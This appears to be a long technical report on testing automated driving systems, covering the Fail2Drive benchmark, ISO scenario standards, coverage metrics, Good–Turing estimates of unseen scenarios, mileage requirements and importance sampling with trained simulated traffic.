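*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) was designed to measure how much of this success depends on familiar scenarios. It has 100 pairs of routes in one of CARLA's towns, and the routes average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic. One uses a standard CARLA situation, and the other makes one change that the systems should not have seen in training. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or a car ahead brakes hard but its brake lights don't work. The changes fall into 17 new classes of scenario.

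They tested seven learned drivers, three times each. On average, the success rate fell by 22.8% of its original value, which works out at 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. The table shows the four strongest learned drivers and a rule-based one:

| System | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
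| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

PlanT 2.0 was the best learned driver on familiar routes but came second to TransFuser++ on the changed ones. Like the rule-based driver, PlanT 2.0 gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator and doesn't have to recognise them in camera images, so its failures on the changed routes came from its driving decisions.

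The size of the drop depended heavily on what the change required. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined the driving score and success rate into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. For the four strongest learned drivers, it changed as follows:

| What the changed route required | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|
| New behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road | −53.6% |
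| Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle | −33.6% |
| Slowing for an unfamiliar object or sign | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | −4.4% |

The small drop for slowing down shows that the learned drivers had learned something more general than the appearance of CARLA's pedestrians. They often braked for deer and zebras, which have long legs and look a little like pedestrians to a detector, but did worse with pigs and crocodiles.

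The systems did much worse when they had to steer round obstacles. CARLA's construction sites always have a warning sign and cones, and the systems had come to depend on one or the other. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s combined score at these sites fell from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0's score was unaffected by some changes of this kind but fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the large sign in the road. On other routes, PlanT 2.0 swerved for a construction site that was not in its way and for a mailbox on the centre line.

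#### Blocked roads and printed walls

In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road. The car should stop and wait 60 seconds, after which the simulator removes the obstacle. Training had included many obstacles, but the systems could always drive round them. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, even though it had the obstacles' exact positions. TransFuser++ did best, with a drop of 26.7%, but it still did not reliably stop. In one case it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed.

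The wall scenario puts a large wall across the road. Four of the five walls carry a life-size photograph of a road, and the fifth is plain brick. All four systems' scores fell from nearly 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in one of the photographs and identified a car in it. It reacted to another wall by changing lanes, and crashed.

Few drivers will ever meet a road printed on a wall, so how the systems came to score 0 matters more than the score itself. A combined score of 0 means that no system got past even the brick wall without a fault. TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures distance and should detect a wall whatever is printed on it. It had the data it needed, but its training had never required it to stop for a wall.

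In a more ordinary scenario, a group of pedestrians walks along the road ahead of the car. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit pedestrians in 87% of cases. Its text output often described a car or a cyclist that was not there, probably because it had learned to follow cars and cyclists.

#### How much of the drop is unfamiliarity

Comparing paired routes is much better than comparing unrelated ones, but the pairs don't always separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Replacing a pedestrian with a deer makes a fair comparison. For the blocked roads, the walls and the pedestrians in the road, however, the familiar route is the same road with nothing on it, so the changed route could be harder simply because it has a hazard. The 53.6% drop includes both effects, so it probably overstates the loss due to unfamiliarity alone.

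The rule-based driver, PDMLite-F2D, lost less than 2%, so the changed routes are solvable and not much harder for a driver with rules for handling them. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle these scenarios, so its result does not show that rules generalise better than learning. A fair comparison would use the original PDM-Lite. PDMLite-F2D also has perfect information about the scene, which a camera-based system does not.

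The scoring can also mislead. SimLingo's stop-sign infraction rate rose from 6% to 33% when textures such as snow or stickers partly covered the signs. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far back from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) argues more broadly that the driving score does not distinguish a correct stop from a failure when a car cannot reach its goal. Fail2Drive avoids this problem at blocked roads by clearing the obstacle after a minute, so a car that waits can still finish.

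The 100 route pairs cover 17 scenario classes, or about six pairs per class, and running each pair three times does not add new situations. The averages over categories are therefore more reliable than the figure for any one obstacle.

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation because CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, but they argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads. That seems too strong for camera-based systems. A system trained on real images might fail in CARLA because the graphics are unfamiliar, yet still stop for a real wall. PlanT 2.0 does not use images, so its failures are harder to dismiss this way.

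### Fail2Drive as the next target

Fail2Drive's public release included its routes, its new objects and a version of the rule-based driver that can produce training examples. Its rules forbid training on any of its scenarios, but developers run the benchmark themselves and submit their own scores, so the rules depend on their honesty. Even a developer who follows the rules can read that learned drivers fail at blocked roads and add different blocked roads to the training data. That would improve the system's driving, but it would also make blocked roads a poor test of how the system handles the unexpected.

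Later systems have begun to do better on these routes. *RoG-DAgger* (August 2026) presents a driver that learns from the moments just before an expert has to take over. On Fail2Drive's changed routes, its success rate was 8 percentage points higher than SimLingo's and its driving score about 2.5 points higher, although TransFuser++ still had the best driving score. It slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads, where SimLingo often drove into the obstacle. Its training did not include that exact scenario, so this is some evidence that it had learned to stop for obstacles in general.

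That kind of evidence will get harder to obtain. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) describes a driving system tested in several configurations, including some that use the general-purpose AI models Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and evaluates it on all 200 Fail2Drive routes. Fail2Drive's rules allow models pretrained on material from the internet. Any such model whose training data runs past April 2026 could have been trained on a description of the printed walls and the correct response to them. A good result might then reflect either sound judgement about an unfamiliar obstacle or knowledge of the test, and the score alone would not show which.

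## Describing the space of driving situations and measuring coverage

Fail2Drive exposed weaknesses in learned drivers because its designers thought of blocked roads and missing traffic cones. An approval test should depend less on what its designers imagine. Test designers need a description of the situation space detailed enough to show which parts their tests have missed, and an estimate of how much driving the description leaves out.

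### From a list of conditions to a scenario that can run

The description starts with the ODD. In the standard ISO 34503, ISO (2023) sorts an ODD's attributes into three groups:

- Scenery is whatever stays in its place, such as junctions, lanes, signs, the road surface and roadworks. Traffic lights count as scenery even though they change.
- Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air, light and radio connections.
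- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

The developer states which attributes the ODD includes or excludes, and under what conditions. The boundaries have to be objective. For example, a tester can check "rainfall below 5 mm an hour" but not "light rain".

The standard distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will drive. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will list everything that occurs there. For example, an ADS designed for dry city streets may still meet a burst water main. ISO therefore wants the ADS to have a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD, and considers it important to test outside the ODD as well as inside. It also requires testers to compare their scenarios with the ODD definition to measure coverage.

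A list of attributes leaves out how the parts of a scene relate to each other. PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated motorway driving, described each scene in six layers. The table applies these layers to a city street where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

| Layer | What it describes | Factors to vary in the van example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Shape, lanes, surface | Lane width |
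| 2. Roadside | Signs, markings, barriers | Type of crossing nearby |
| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks, diversions | Layout of roadworks |
| 4. Objects | Vehicles and people, and what they do | Vehicle's speed, pedestrian's speed, pedestrian's height, distance at which the pedestrian appears |
| 5. Environment | Weather, light | Light, rainfall |
| 6. Digital information | Maps, radio messages | Age of the map |

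Working through the layers helps designers notice what they have forgotten. A designer who starts with the story of the pedestrian and the van will think of speeds and distances but may overlook the map. Yet Waymo had to delete a junction from its vehicle's digital map to make a similar track test work.

The designer then makes the scenario more precise in four steps, which ISO 34503 calls functional, abstract, logical and concrete:

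1. The functional scenario is a description in words: a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into the path of the ADS.
2. The abstract scenario puts this into a form that a computer can process, including relationships such as "the van is between the pedestrian and the ADS".
3. The logical scenario gives each parameter a range. The vehicle's speed might be 20 to 60 km/h, and the pedestrian might appear 5 to 40 metres ahead.
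4. The concrete scenario might have the vehicle at 40 km/h and the pedestrian 15 metres ahead, in daylight on a dry road.

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle in this concrete scenario stops in about 11 metres, 4 metres short of the pedestrian. From 60 km/h it would need 22 metres and could not stop in time. The ranges in a logical scenario therefore include some cases where braking cannot prevent a crash. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, most methods that search for critical situations ignore what the vehicle is physically able to do, and so reject systems unfairly. A reference driver can help identify cases where braking cannot prevent a crash. But the tester should not discard them all, because a careful driver might have passed the van at 30 km/h and stopped in time.

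ISO 34502, the standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, groups scenarios by whether they concern perception, traffic or vehicle control. The van example can test all three. The van makes perception harder by hiding the pedestrian, the pedestrian's sudden movement is a traffic problem, and a wet road would make the vehicle harder to control. A designer who varied only the pedestrian's speed would learn little about perception or vehicle control.

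### Ten factors, ten million tests

If the designer picks five values for each of the ten factors in the table, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At ten seconds per run, a thousand simulators could run them all in about 27 hours. On a test track, at ten minutes per run, the same tests would take 186 years.

Simulation also becomes too slow as factors are added. With ten more factors, a single functional scenario has about 95 trillion combinations, and the thousand simulators would need 30,000 years to run them. Even then, tests at 40 and 50 km/h would miss a fault that appears only between 42 and 47 km/h.

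A covering design reduces the number of tests by giving up on full combinations. In a pairwise design, every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Any two factors have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so a pairwise design needs at least 25 tests. That is enough for up to six factors. For ten factors, 45 tests are enough, and a designer can construct them by hand:

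1. Number the values of each factor from 0 to 4. Split the factors into two groups of five, and number the factors in each group from 0 to 4.
2. Choose two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 4. Give factor m in both groups the value a × m + b, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The 25 choices of a and b give 25 tests.
3. These tests include every pair of values except where factor m in one group and factor m in the other have different values. To add those pairs, set every factor in one group to x and every factor in the other to y. The 20 ways of choosing two different numbers, x and y, give 20 more tests.

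Computer searches can find somewhat smaller designs. Either way, a few dozen tests include all 1,125 pairs of values. If the vehicle fails whenever it is dark and raining heavily, it will fail at least one of these tests.

The design doesn't guarantee that every combination of three values is tested. It might therefore miss the failure of a vehicle that detects children at night, children in heavy rain, and adults at night in heavy rain, but not a child at night in heavy rain. Ten factors with five values each have 15,000 combinations of three values, and each test contains 120 of them, so the 45 tests can include at most 5,400, or 36%. Including every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests, and including every combination of four takes at least 625. These numbers are still manageable in simulation, so a tester using simulation has little reason to stop at pairs.

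Even a fault triggered by only two values can go undetected if something else in the test hides it. If the only test with darkness and heavy rain also has roadworks, the vehicle may already be moving too slowly for the fault to show when the pedestrian appears. The guarantee also assumes that the same test always gives the same result. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* adds a related condition called determinacy: a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre should also complete it when a test starts partway through the manoeuvre. Many autopilots lack this property, so a tester should repeat tests and start some of them from intermediate positions.

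Some differences that matter are hard to express as factors. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a portable one. The car should stop at the fixed sign and go when the way is clear, but at the portable sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a design that combined those three objects in every possible way could still miss the difference unless someone realised that it matters whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

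### Four measures of coverage

Coverage is a percentage, and it depends on what the tester decides to count:

- Attribute coverage is the share of listed values that appear in at least one test.
- Combination coverage is the share of pairs, triples or larger combinations that appear.
- Exposure coverage is the share of real driving that the tests represent.
- Behaviour coverage is the share of required skills, such as merging or giving way, that the vehicle has had to demonstrate.

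A set of tests can do very well on one of these measures and very badly on another. Suppose that, in real encounters with pedestrians behind vans, each factor takes its most common value 90% of the time and each of its other four values 2.5% of the time, and that the factors are independent. The table compares three sets of tests. An encounter counts as covered only if some test matches it on all ten factors.

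| Set of tests | Values included | Pairs included | Real encounters matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tests, with each value used once | 100% | 20% | Almost none |
| 41 tests, changing one factor at a time | 100% | 36% | 74% |
| 45 tests, pairwise | 100% | 100% | Almost none |

The first of the 41 tests uses the most common value of every factor, and each of the others changes one factor. Together they match 0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 74% of encounters, but they include only 9 of the 25 pairs of values for any two factors. The 45 pairwise tests include every pair, but most of their situations are unusual. If the designer numbers the values so that no pairwise test has more than four of the most common ones, these tests together match fewer than one in 100 million real encounters.

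The pairwise tests are better for finding faults, while the 41 tests are closer to ordinary driving. Neither set covers much behaviour, because every test involves a pedestrian stepping out. The Mcity test, by comparison, covers 14 competencies. But a test with one easy example of each competency would have full behaviour coverage and no difficult situations. Mcity (2019) proposed combining demonstrations of competence with the situations that lead to the most common crashes and with "corner cases" that push a system to its limits.

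A set of scenarios can score 100% on a coverage metric and still miss some of the driving it was drawn from. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, analysed drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and labelled them with 18 tags for the types, positions and movements of nearby vehicles. Every tag appeared at least ten times in every category, so tag coverage was 100%. But for about a quarter of the recorded time, none of the ten categories described what was happening.

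That gap was mostly harmless, because in those moments nearby vehicles were doing nothing on the list or there were none nearby. De Gelder and colleagues calculate that adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise time coverage to 100% as well. But adding a category could also hide a dangerous gap, because a vague enough category will cover anything. The tags also left out the weather, so full tag coverage was no evidence about driving in rain. De Gelder and colleagues suggest reporting separate figures for different sets of tags, such as weather or road types.

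Testers can also measure coverage inside the vehicle. *Adaptive functional testing for autonomous trucks* (Elgharbawy, Scherhaufer and colleagues, 2019) lists six kinds of coverage for automated trucks: driving scenarios, functional requirements, software structure, system integration, performance and training data. If a developer's report says only "95% coverage", a tester should first ask what the developer counted.

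Exposure coverage is the most useful measure for predicting how often a vehicle will fail, but nobody knows real traffic well enough to measure it exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares the mix of conditions in a set of tests with the mix in the target operational domain, and treats the real mix as uncertain. An exposure figure should therefore come with a margin of error.

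The newest ISO standard in this area, ISO 34505 of 2025, sets out how to rate individual scenarios by exposure, complexity and danger, and defines a general method for turning them into test cases, according to *我国牵头制定！这一自动驾驶新国际标准正式发布* (天天值得买, 2026). Separate ratings are sensible because a rare scenario may still be dangerous enough to need a test.

Coverage can become a training target. A developer that has to report attribute coverage can reach 100% sooner by listing fewer attributes, or by replacing five levels of rainfall with "wet" and "dry". UN rules expect tests to cover the ODD, so this incentive will matter in approvals. The approval body should set the attributes and their values before the developer reports any results.

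### Estimating what the list leaves out

Tests can cover every situation on a list and still miss situations that nobody listed. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) asked how much driving data a developer must collect before concluding that it contains every type of scenario. They treated this like working out how many football cards a collector must draw to get the full set.

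Their method adds an imaginary, undiscovered type of scenario with a chosen frequency, then simulates random draws until every type has appeared. If the undiscovered type makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios and all the known types are more common, the developer needs about 3,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The chance of missing it 3,000 times in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The requirement rises to about 46,000 when some known types occur only once in 10,000 scenarios, because the draws must include those types too.

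The amount of data needed depends heavily on how finely the developer sorts it. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort motorway scenarios from the same drone recordings. For an undiscovered type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, they needed about 3,900 scenarios with 64 categories, but about 30,000 with 128. Their training set of 9,841 scenarios was therefore large enough for 64 categories but too small for 128. These figures are approximate, because they ran fewer simulations than the method calls for and had balanced the data so that lane changes were as common as staying in lane, unlike on a real motorway.

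Automatic sorting can find patterns that no expert listed, but only in the features it is given. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) makes this point about clustering methods in general. Roßberg and colleagues recorded the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a ladder lying in the road could not form a category of its own.

The card-collecting argument also has a gap. It can rule out any single undiscovered type above a certain frequency, but many rarer types may remain. If 1,000 undiscovered types each make up 1 in 100,000 scenarios, together they account for 1% of scenarios.

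#### The Good–Turing estimate

The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of all the missing kinds. It needs only two numbers:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events

If 120 kinds of event appear only once in a log of 10,000 events, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%. This is because 120 of the logged events have no other event of their kind in the log, so each would have been new if it had come last. The next event should have about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same kind of driving.

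Statisticians call this probability the missing mass, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the term in detail. *STADS* (2018), which applies the estimators to software testing, cites the statistician I. J. Good as saying that Alan Turing developed them while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. Dividing 1 by the estimate gives the expected number of further events until a new kind appears, which is about 83 for an estimate of 1.2%.

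The estimate assumes that events are independent and that driving conditions stay the same, so an estimate from a summer log does not apply to driving in snow. Repeated sightings of one event can also make the estimate too low. If 30 test cars pass the same fallen tree, "fallen tree" appears 30 times in the log and looks like a familiar kind of event, so the tester should count that tree only once.

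The choice of categories matters even more here than in the card-collecting method. The estimate is 100% if every event counts as unique, and close to zero if all events belong to one category. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gave 14 categories, and also sorting them by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the number to 78. With still finer categories, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples. A tester should therefore fix the categories before counting, and separate two events only if the difference could change what the vehicle ought to do.

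A new kind of event is not necessarily dangerous. A person in a dinosaur costume may be new to the log, but the vehicle only has to treat them as a pedestrian. *ADS residual risk* (2021), a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, argues that methods like the one in *STADS* fall far short of measuring the risk that remains in an ADS. These methods estimate how many faults a testing campaign would still find if it ran forever, but a safety decision also depends on how likely each fault is on the road. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each category by its consequences, which would help if someone could set the weights for situations that nobody has seen.

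Language models and other generative AI could help by suggesting situations for the list. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies, most of which used such models to create or adapt test scenarios. The models often performed poorly on situations that were rare in their own data, where a designer most needs suggestions. The review covers work up to early 2025, and newer models may do better. AI suggestions can make the list longer, but they are not a random sample of driving, so a tester cannot use them in a Good–Turing estimate.

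### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Developers commonly deal with surprises by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it, and driving on. Whether this works depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagines two vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One faces 100 equally common kinds of surprise, and the other faces 100,000. Both drive a billion test miles, and their developers then fix every kind that appeared.

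| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Practically all | About 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Probably none | About 990 |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

The vehicle that faces 100,000 kinds of rare event is hardly any safer after a thousand successful fixes. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that many individually rare events together make up a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the vehicle and fixing the failures that occur.

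Koopman left open in 2018 whether driving has a heavy tail, and measurement can partly answer the question. The two vehicles have the same number of surprises, but the Good–Turing estimate, which is the share of surprises whose kind has been seen only once, is near zero with 100 kinds and about 990 / 1,000, or 99%, with 100,000 kinds. That 99% is also the share of surprises that would remain after the fixes. A developer that claims to have found most of the surprises should therefore report how many kinds it has seen only once.

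*Surprise Metrics* (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises occur, counting only those that reveal gaps in the requirements or in the description of the ODD, not ordinary software bugs. If surprises still occur every hour, they will probably keep occurring that often after deployment. Tracking them works only if the developer looks for them, including in near misses and harmless odd behaviour.

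One reply to Koopman is that a single fix can work for several kinds of surprise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 2,000 families of 50, and fixing one kind fixes its whole family. A thousand surprises would then reach about 39% of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise to about 1.65 million miles instead of 1.01 million. Fail2Drive suggests that real systems are somewhere between fixing one kind at a time and fixing whole families. Learned drivers often braked for animals they had never seen, but had not learned to wait at a blocked road.

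Fixes can also be narrow, as when some carmakers changed only one side of their cars for the small overlap test. Some fixes do not solve even the original problem. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and that the attempt failed. Koopman, who wrote the paper, speculates that systems trained as a single network are harder to correct.

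Another reply is that a vehicle can be safe enough without having seen every surprise. Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, and Waymo surely had not found every surprise by then. Koopman agrees that developers don't need to find them all, but thinks that finding enough to make the remaining risk acceptable could easily take another decade, if it is possible at all. Waymo's results are good evidence about common crashes, but weaker evidence about rare events that could hurt many people at once.

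Robotaxi companies already rely on people for some of these situations. When a car cannot determine what to do, it can request help from a remote assistant. Koopman considers this a reasonable solution if the car detects that it needs help, the assistant understands the scene and makes the right decision, and there is enough time and control to act. Detecting the need for help remains a hard technical problem. A power cut could also cause hundreds of cars to request help at once.

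A tester can present situations from outside the agreed list and score whether the vehicle notices that something is wrong, slows down or stops in a safe place, and asks for help early enough. If the test includes remote assistance, the assistants should have the same workload and delays as in normal service. The tester should also include harmless but unusual scenes, so that a vehicle cannot score well by stopping for everything unusual.

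## Choosing scenarios and working out how many are enough

Driving on public roads exposes a vehicle to situations at their real frequencies, including situations nobody thought to list. But road testing is slow because serious crashes are rare, even with human drivers, and this is the main reason testers need other methods.

### Why road testing takes so long

In 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher.

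If a vehicle's true death rate is F per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. A vehicle with the human rate could get through a short test by luck, so the test has to be long enough to leave such a vehicle only a 5% chance:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

With F at 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A more dangerous vehicle would be even less likely to drive that far with a clean record, so a clean record over that distance shows with 95% confidence that the vehicle is no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. By the same formula, n independent runs without a failure in other tests show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

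Less serious events need fewer miles, and proving an improvement needs far more:

| Miles needed to show that a vehicle is | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than human drivers, if its true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

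The second row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The first row is a bare minimum, because a single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Good vehicles would also often fail the 275-million-mile test, since one with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

Kalra and Paddock assumed 100 cars because no known fleet was larger at the time. A fleet of 3,000 could drive 275 million miles in five months. A company that already runs a large service can therefore collect this evidence, but too late to inform the original licensing decision.

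### What a software update does to the evidence

Road miles are evidence about the software version that drove them. If a developer released an update every six weeks and restarted the mileage count each time, it would need nearly 11,000 cars driving day and night to reach 275 million miles before the next update.

Restarting the mileage count from zero is too strict for a small change, but counting every old mile is too generous. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that one can be sure all the mileage is relevant only if nothing changes. It also objects that RAND's calculation ignores everything known about a vehicle before it drives, although developers take many precautions first.

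That objection can make a large difference. Suppose a vehicle's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice it. An assessor who thinks both equally likely needs 142 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that the lower rate is the true one. An assessor who is already 80% sure from engineering evidence needs 75 million. But if the 80% comes from a test that the developer trained for, it may be far too high.

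After an update, a tester can simulate the old and new versions in the same situations and concentrate new tests where they behave differently. The choice of situations is therefore important.

### Four ways to choose scenarios

| Source of scenarios | Main use | Does it give a crash rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash records | Checking situations known to hurt people | No |
| Random draw from recorded traffic | Estimating how often a vehicle will crash | Yes, but slowly |
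| Search for failures | Finding faults to fix | No |
| Oversampling dangerous moments, then reweighting | Estimating the rate of rare crashes | Yes, if the traffic model is right |

Crash records are a sensible place to start. The 14 scenarios in the University of Michigan's Mcity test cover crash types that account for 71.5% of crashes in the kind of urban driving it examines. But crash records show where human drivers fail, and an ADS may fail elsewhere. They also leave out the times when the same situation ended safely, so they don't show how often it leads to a crash. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the paper that describes the test, cites a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test made up only of dramatic situations would therefore miss most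 of these crashes. The finding doesn't mean that ordinary situations are riskier per mile, because most driving is ordinary.

#### Drawing at random

A random draw avoids this bias. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, used recordings from instrumented cars in Michigan to count how often drivers changed lanes or chose each of 31 levels of acceleration in a given situation. Their simulated drivers chose actions with the same probabilities. If the model is accurate, an ADS will crash in this simulated traffic as often as it would on the road.

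The vehicle will therefore crash very rarely. To estimate its crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, a tester has to see about (1.645 / 0.3)² = 30 crashes. At one crash per 100,000 junction crossings, that takes about 3 million crossings.

#### Searching for failures

A search reaches failures much sooner because it uses each result to choose the next test. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, searched for faults in the planning software of Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu:

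1. They chose a route through situations that Apollo's code treats separately, such as a left turn at traffic lights.
2. They made random changes to the positions and manoeuvres of the other vehicles.
3. They ran each version in a simulator and scored it by how close Apollo came to crashing, getting stuck or failing to finish.
4. They kept the highest-scoring versions, changed them again and repeated the process.

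Running 20,635 tests revealed 520 hazardous behaviours, which were traced to 15 root causes. Patching four of these causes eliminated the problems they produced.

The 520 failures are 2.5% of the tests, but this percentage doesn't measure how often Apollo would fail on the road, because the search keeps returning to whatever has already caused trouble. A fault that would appear once in a billion miles can produce dozens of failures. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the vehicle may be good or the search may be poor. SafePlanner also relies on the structure of Apollo's code for its list of situations to test, and a system trained as a single neural network has no such list.

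#### Reweighting dangerous moments

Importance sampling also makes dangerous events more common, but it keeps track of how much more common so that the tester can correct for it. Suppose that another driver runs a red light in 1 of every 10,000 junction crossings, and that an ADS crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true rate is one crash per 100,000 crossings. The tester could estimate it like this:

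1. Run 1,000 crossings and have another driver run the red light in 500 of them.
2. Count the crashes. With 50 crashes, the raw rate is 5%.
3. Work out the weight of each crash. Red-light running was 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road (0.5 / 0.0001), so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of crossings: 50 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000.

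This gives the right answer, and about 570 crossings would be enough for the 30% margin of error, instead of 3 million.

The estimate depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000, which comes from the traffic model, not the test. If drivers really run the light once in 2,000 crossings, the true crash rate is five times higher. The test would still give 1 in 100,000, and more runs would only make the wrong answer look more precise. Liu and Feng (2024) warn in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that inaccurate simulated behaviour can make a vehicle look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Rare behaviour is the hardest to model. The 2021 traffic model used about 14,000 recorded lane changes, so a reckless manoeuvre that happens once in 100,000 lane changes would probably not be in the data.

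The method can also give a wrong estimate when a vehicle fails where the tester did not expect it to. Suppose the ADS also crashes once in 100,000 ordinary crossings, which doubles its true crash rate. The test includes only 500 ordinary crossings, so there is a 99.5% chance that no such crash occurs and the estimate is half the true rate. If one did occur, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to 1 in 500. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but the estimate from a single round of testing can be badly wrong. The tester should therefore look for crashes with large weights and run more ordinary driving than the calculation suggests.

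Longer drives create another problem, because the weight of a crash is the product of the weights for every moment the tester altered. Suppose each alteration multiplies the weight by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average weight stays at 1, but after 100 alterations a typical drive has a weight below one millionth, and the estimate depends on a few drives with very large weights. The 2021 method avoids this by altering only one vehicle at a time, at selected moments. This simplification is reasonable because about 91.5% of deaths on American roads in 2018 occurred in crashes that involved only one or two vehicles.

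### Training the traffic to test the car

Someone still has to decide which vehicle should do something dangerous, and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make this decision. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward, and set the reward higher for choices that made the crash estimate less variable.

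Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly at this because almost nothing dangerous can happen at most moments, and those moments add only noise to the training. Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is why they call the method dense. They first tried it on a simpler task, in which the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and tried to make the car crash. Removing 99.3% of the time steps let the network learn, while the ordinary method made no progress. In one crash, three vehicles boxed the car in together. Because that task was a failure search, we can learn little about real traffic from its crashes.

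For the main task, the network had to keep track of probabilities. The table compares how many tests each approach needed for a 30% margin of error:

| Setting | Random draw | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m drives | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km drives | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
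| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on Mcity's urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source ADS, drove on real roads with no other vehicles. A computer added virtual traffic that reacted to the car's movements, and the car responded as if the traffic were there.

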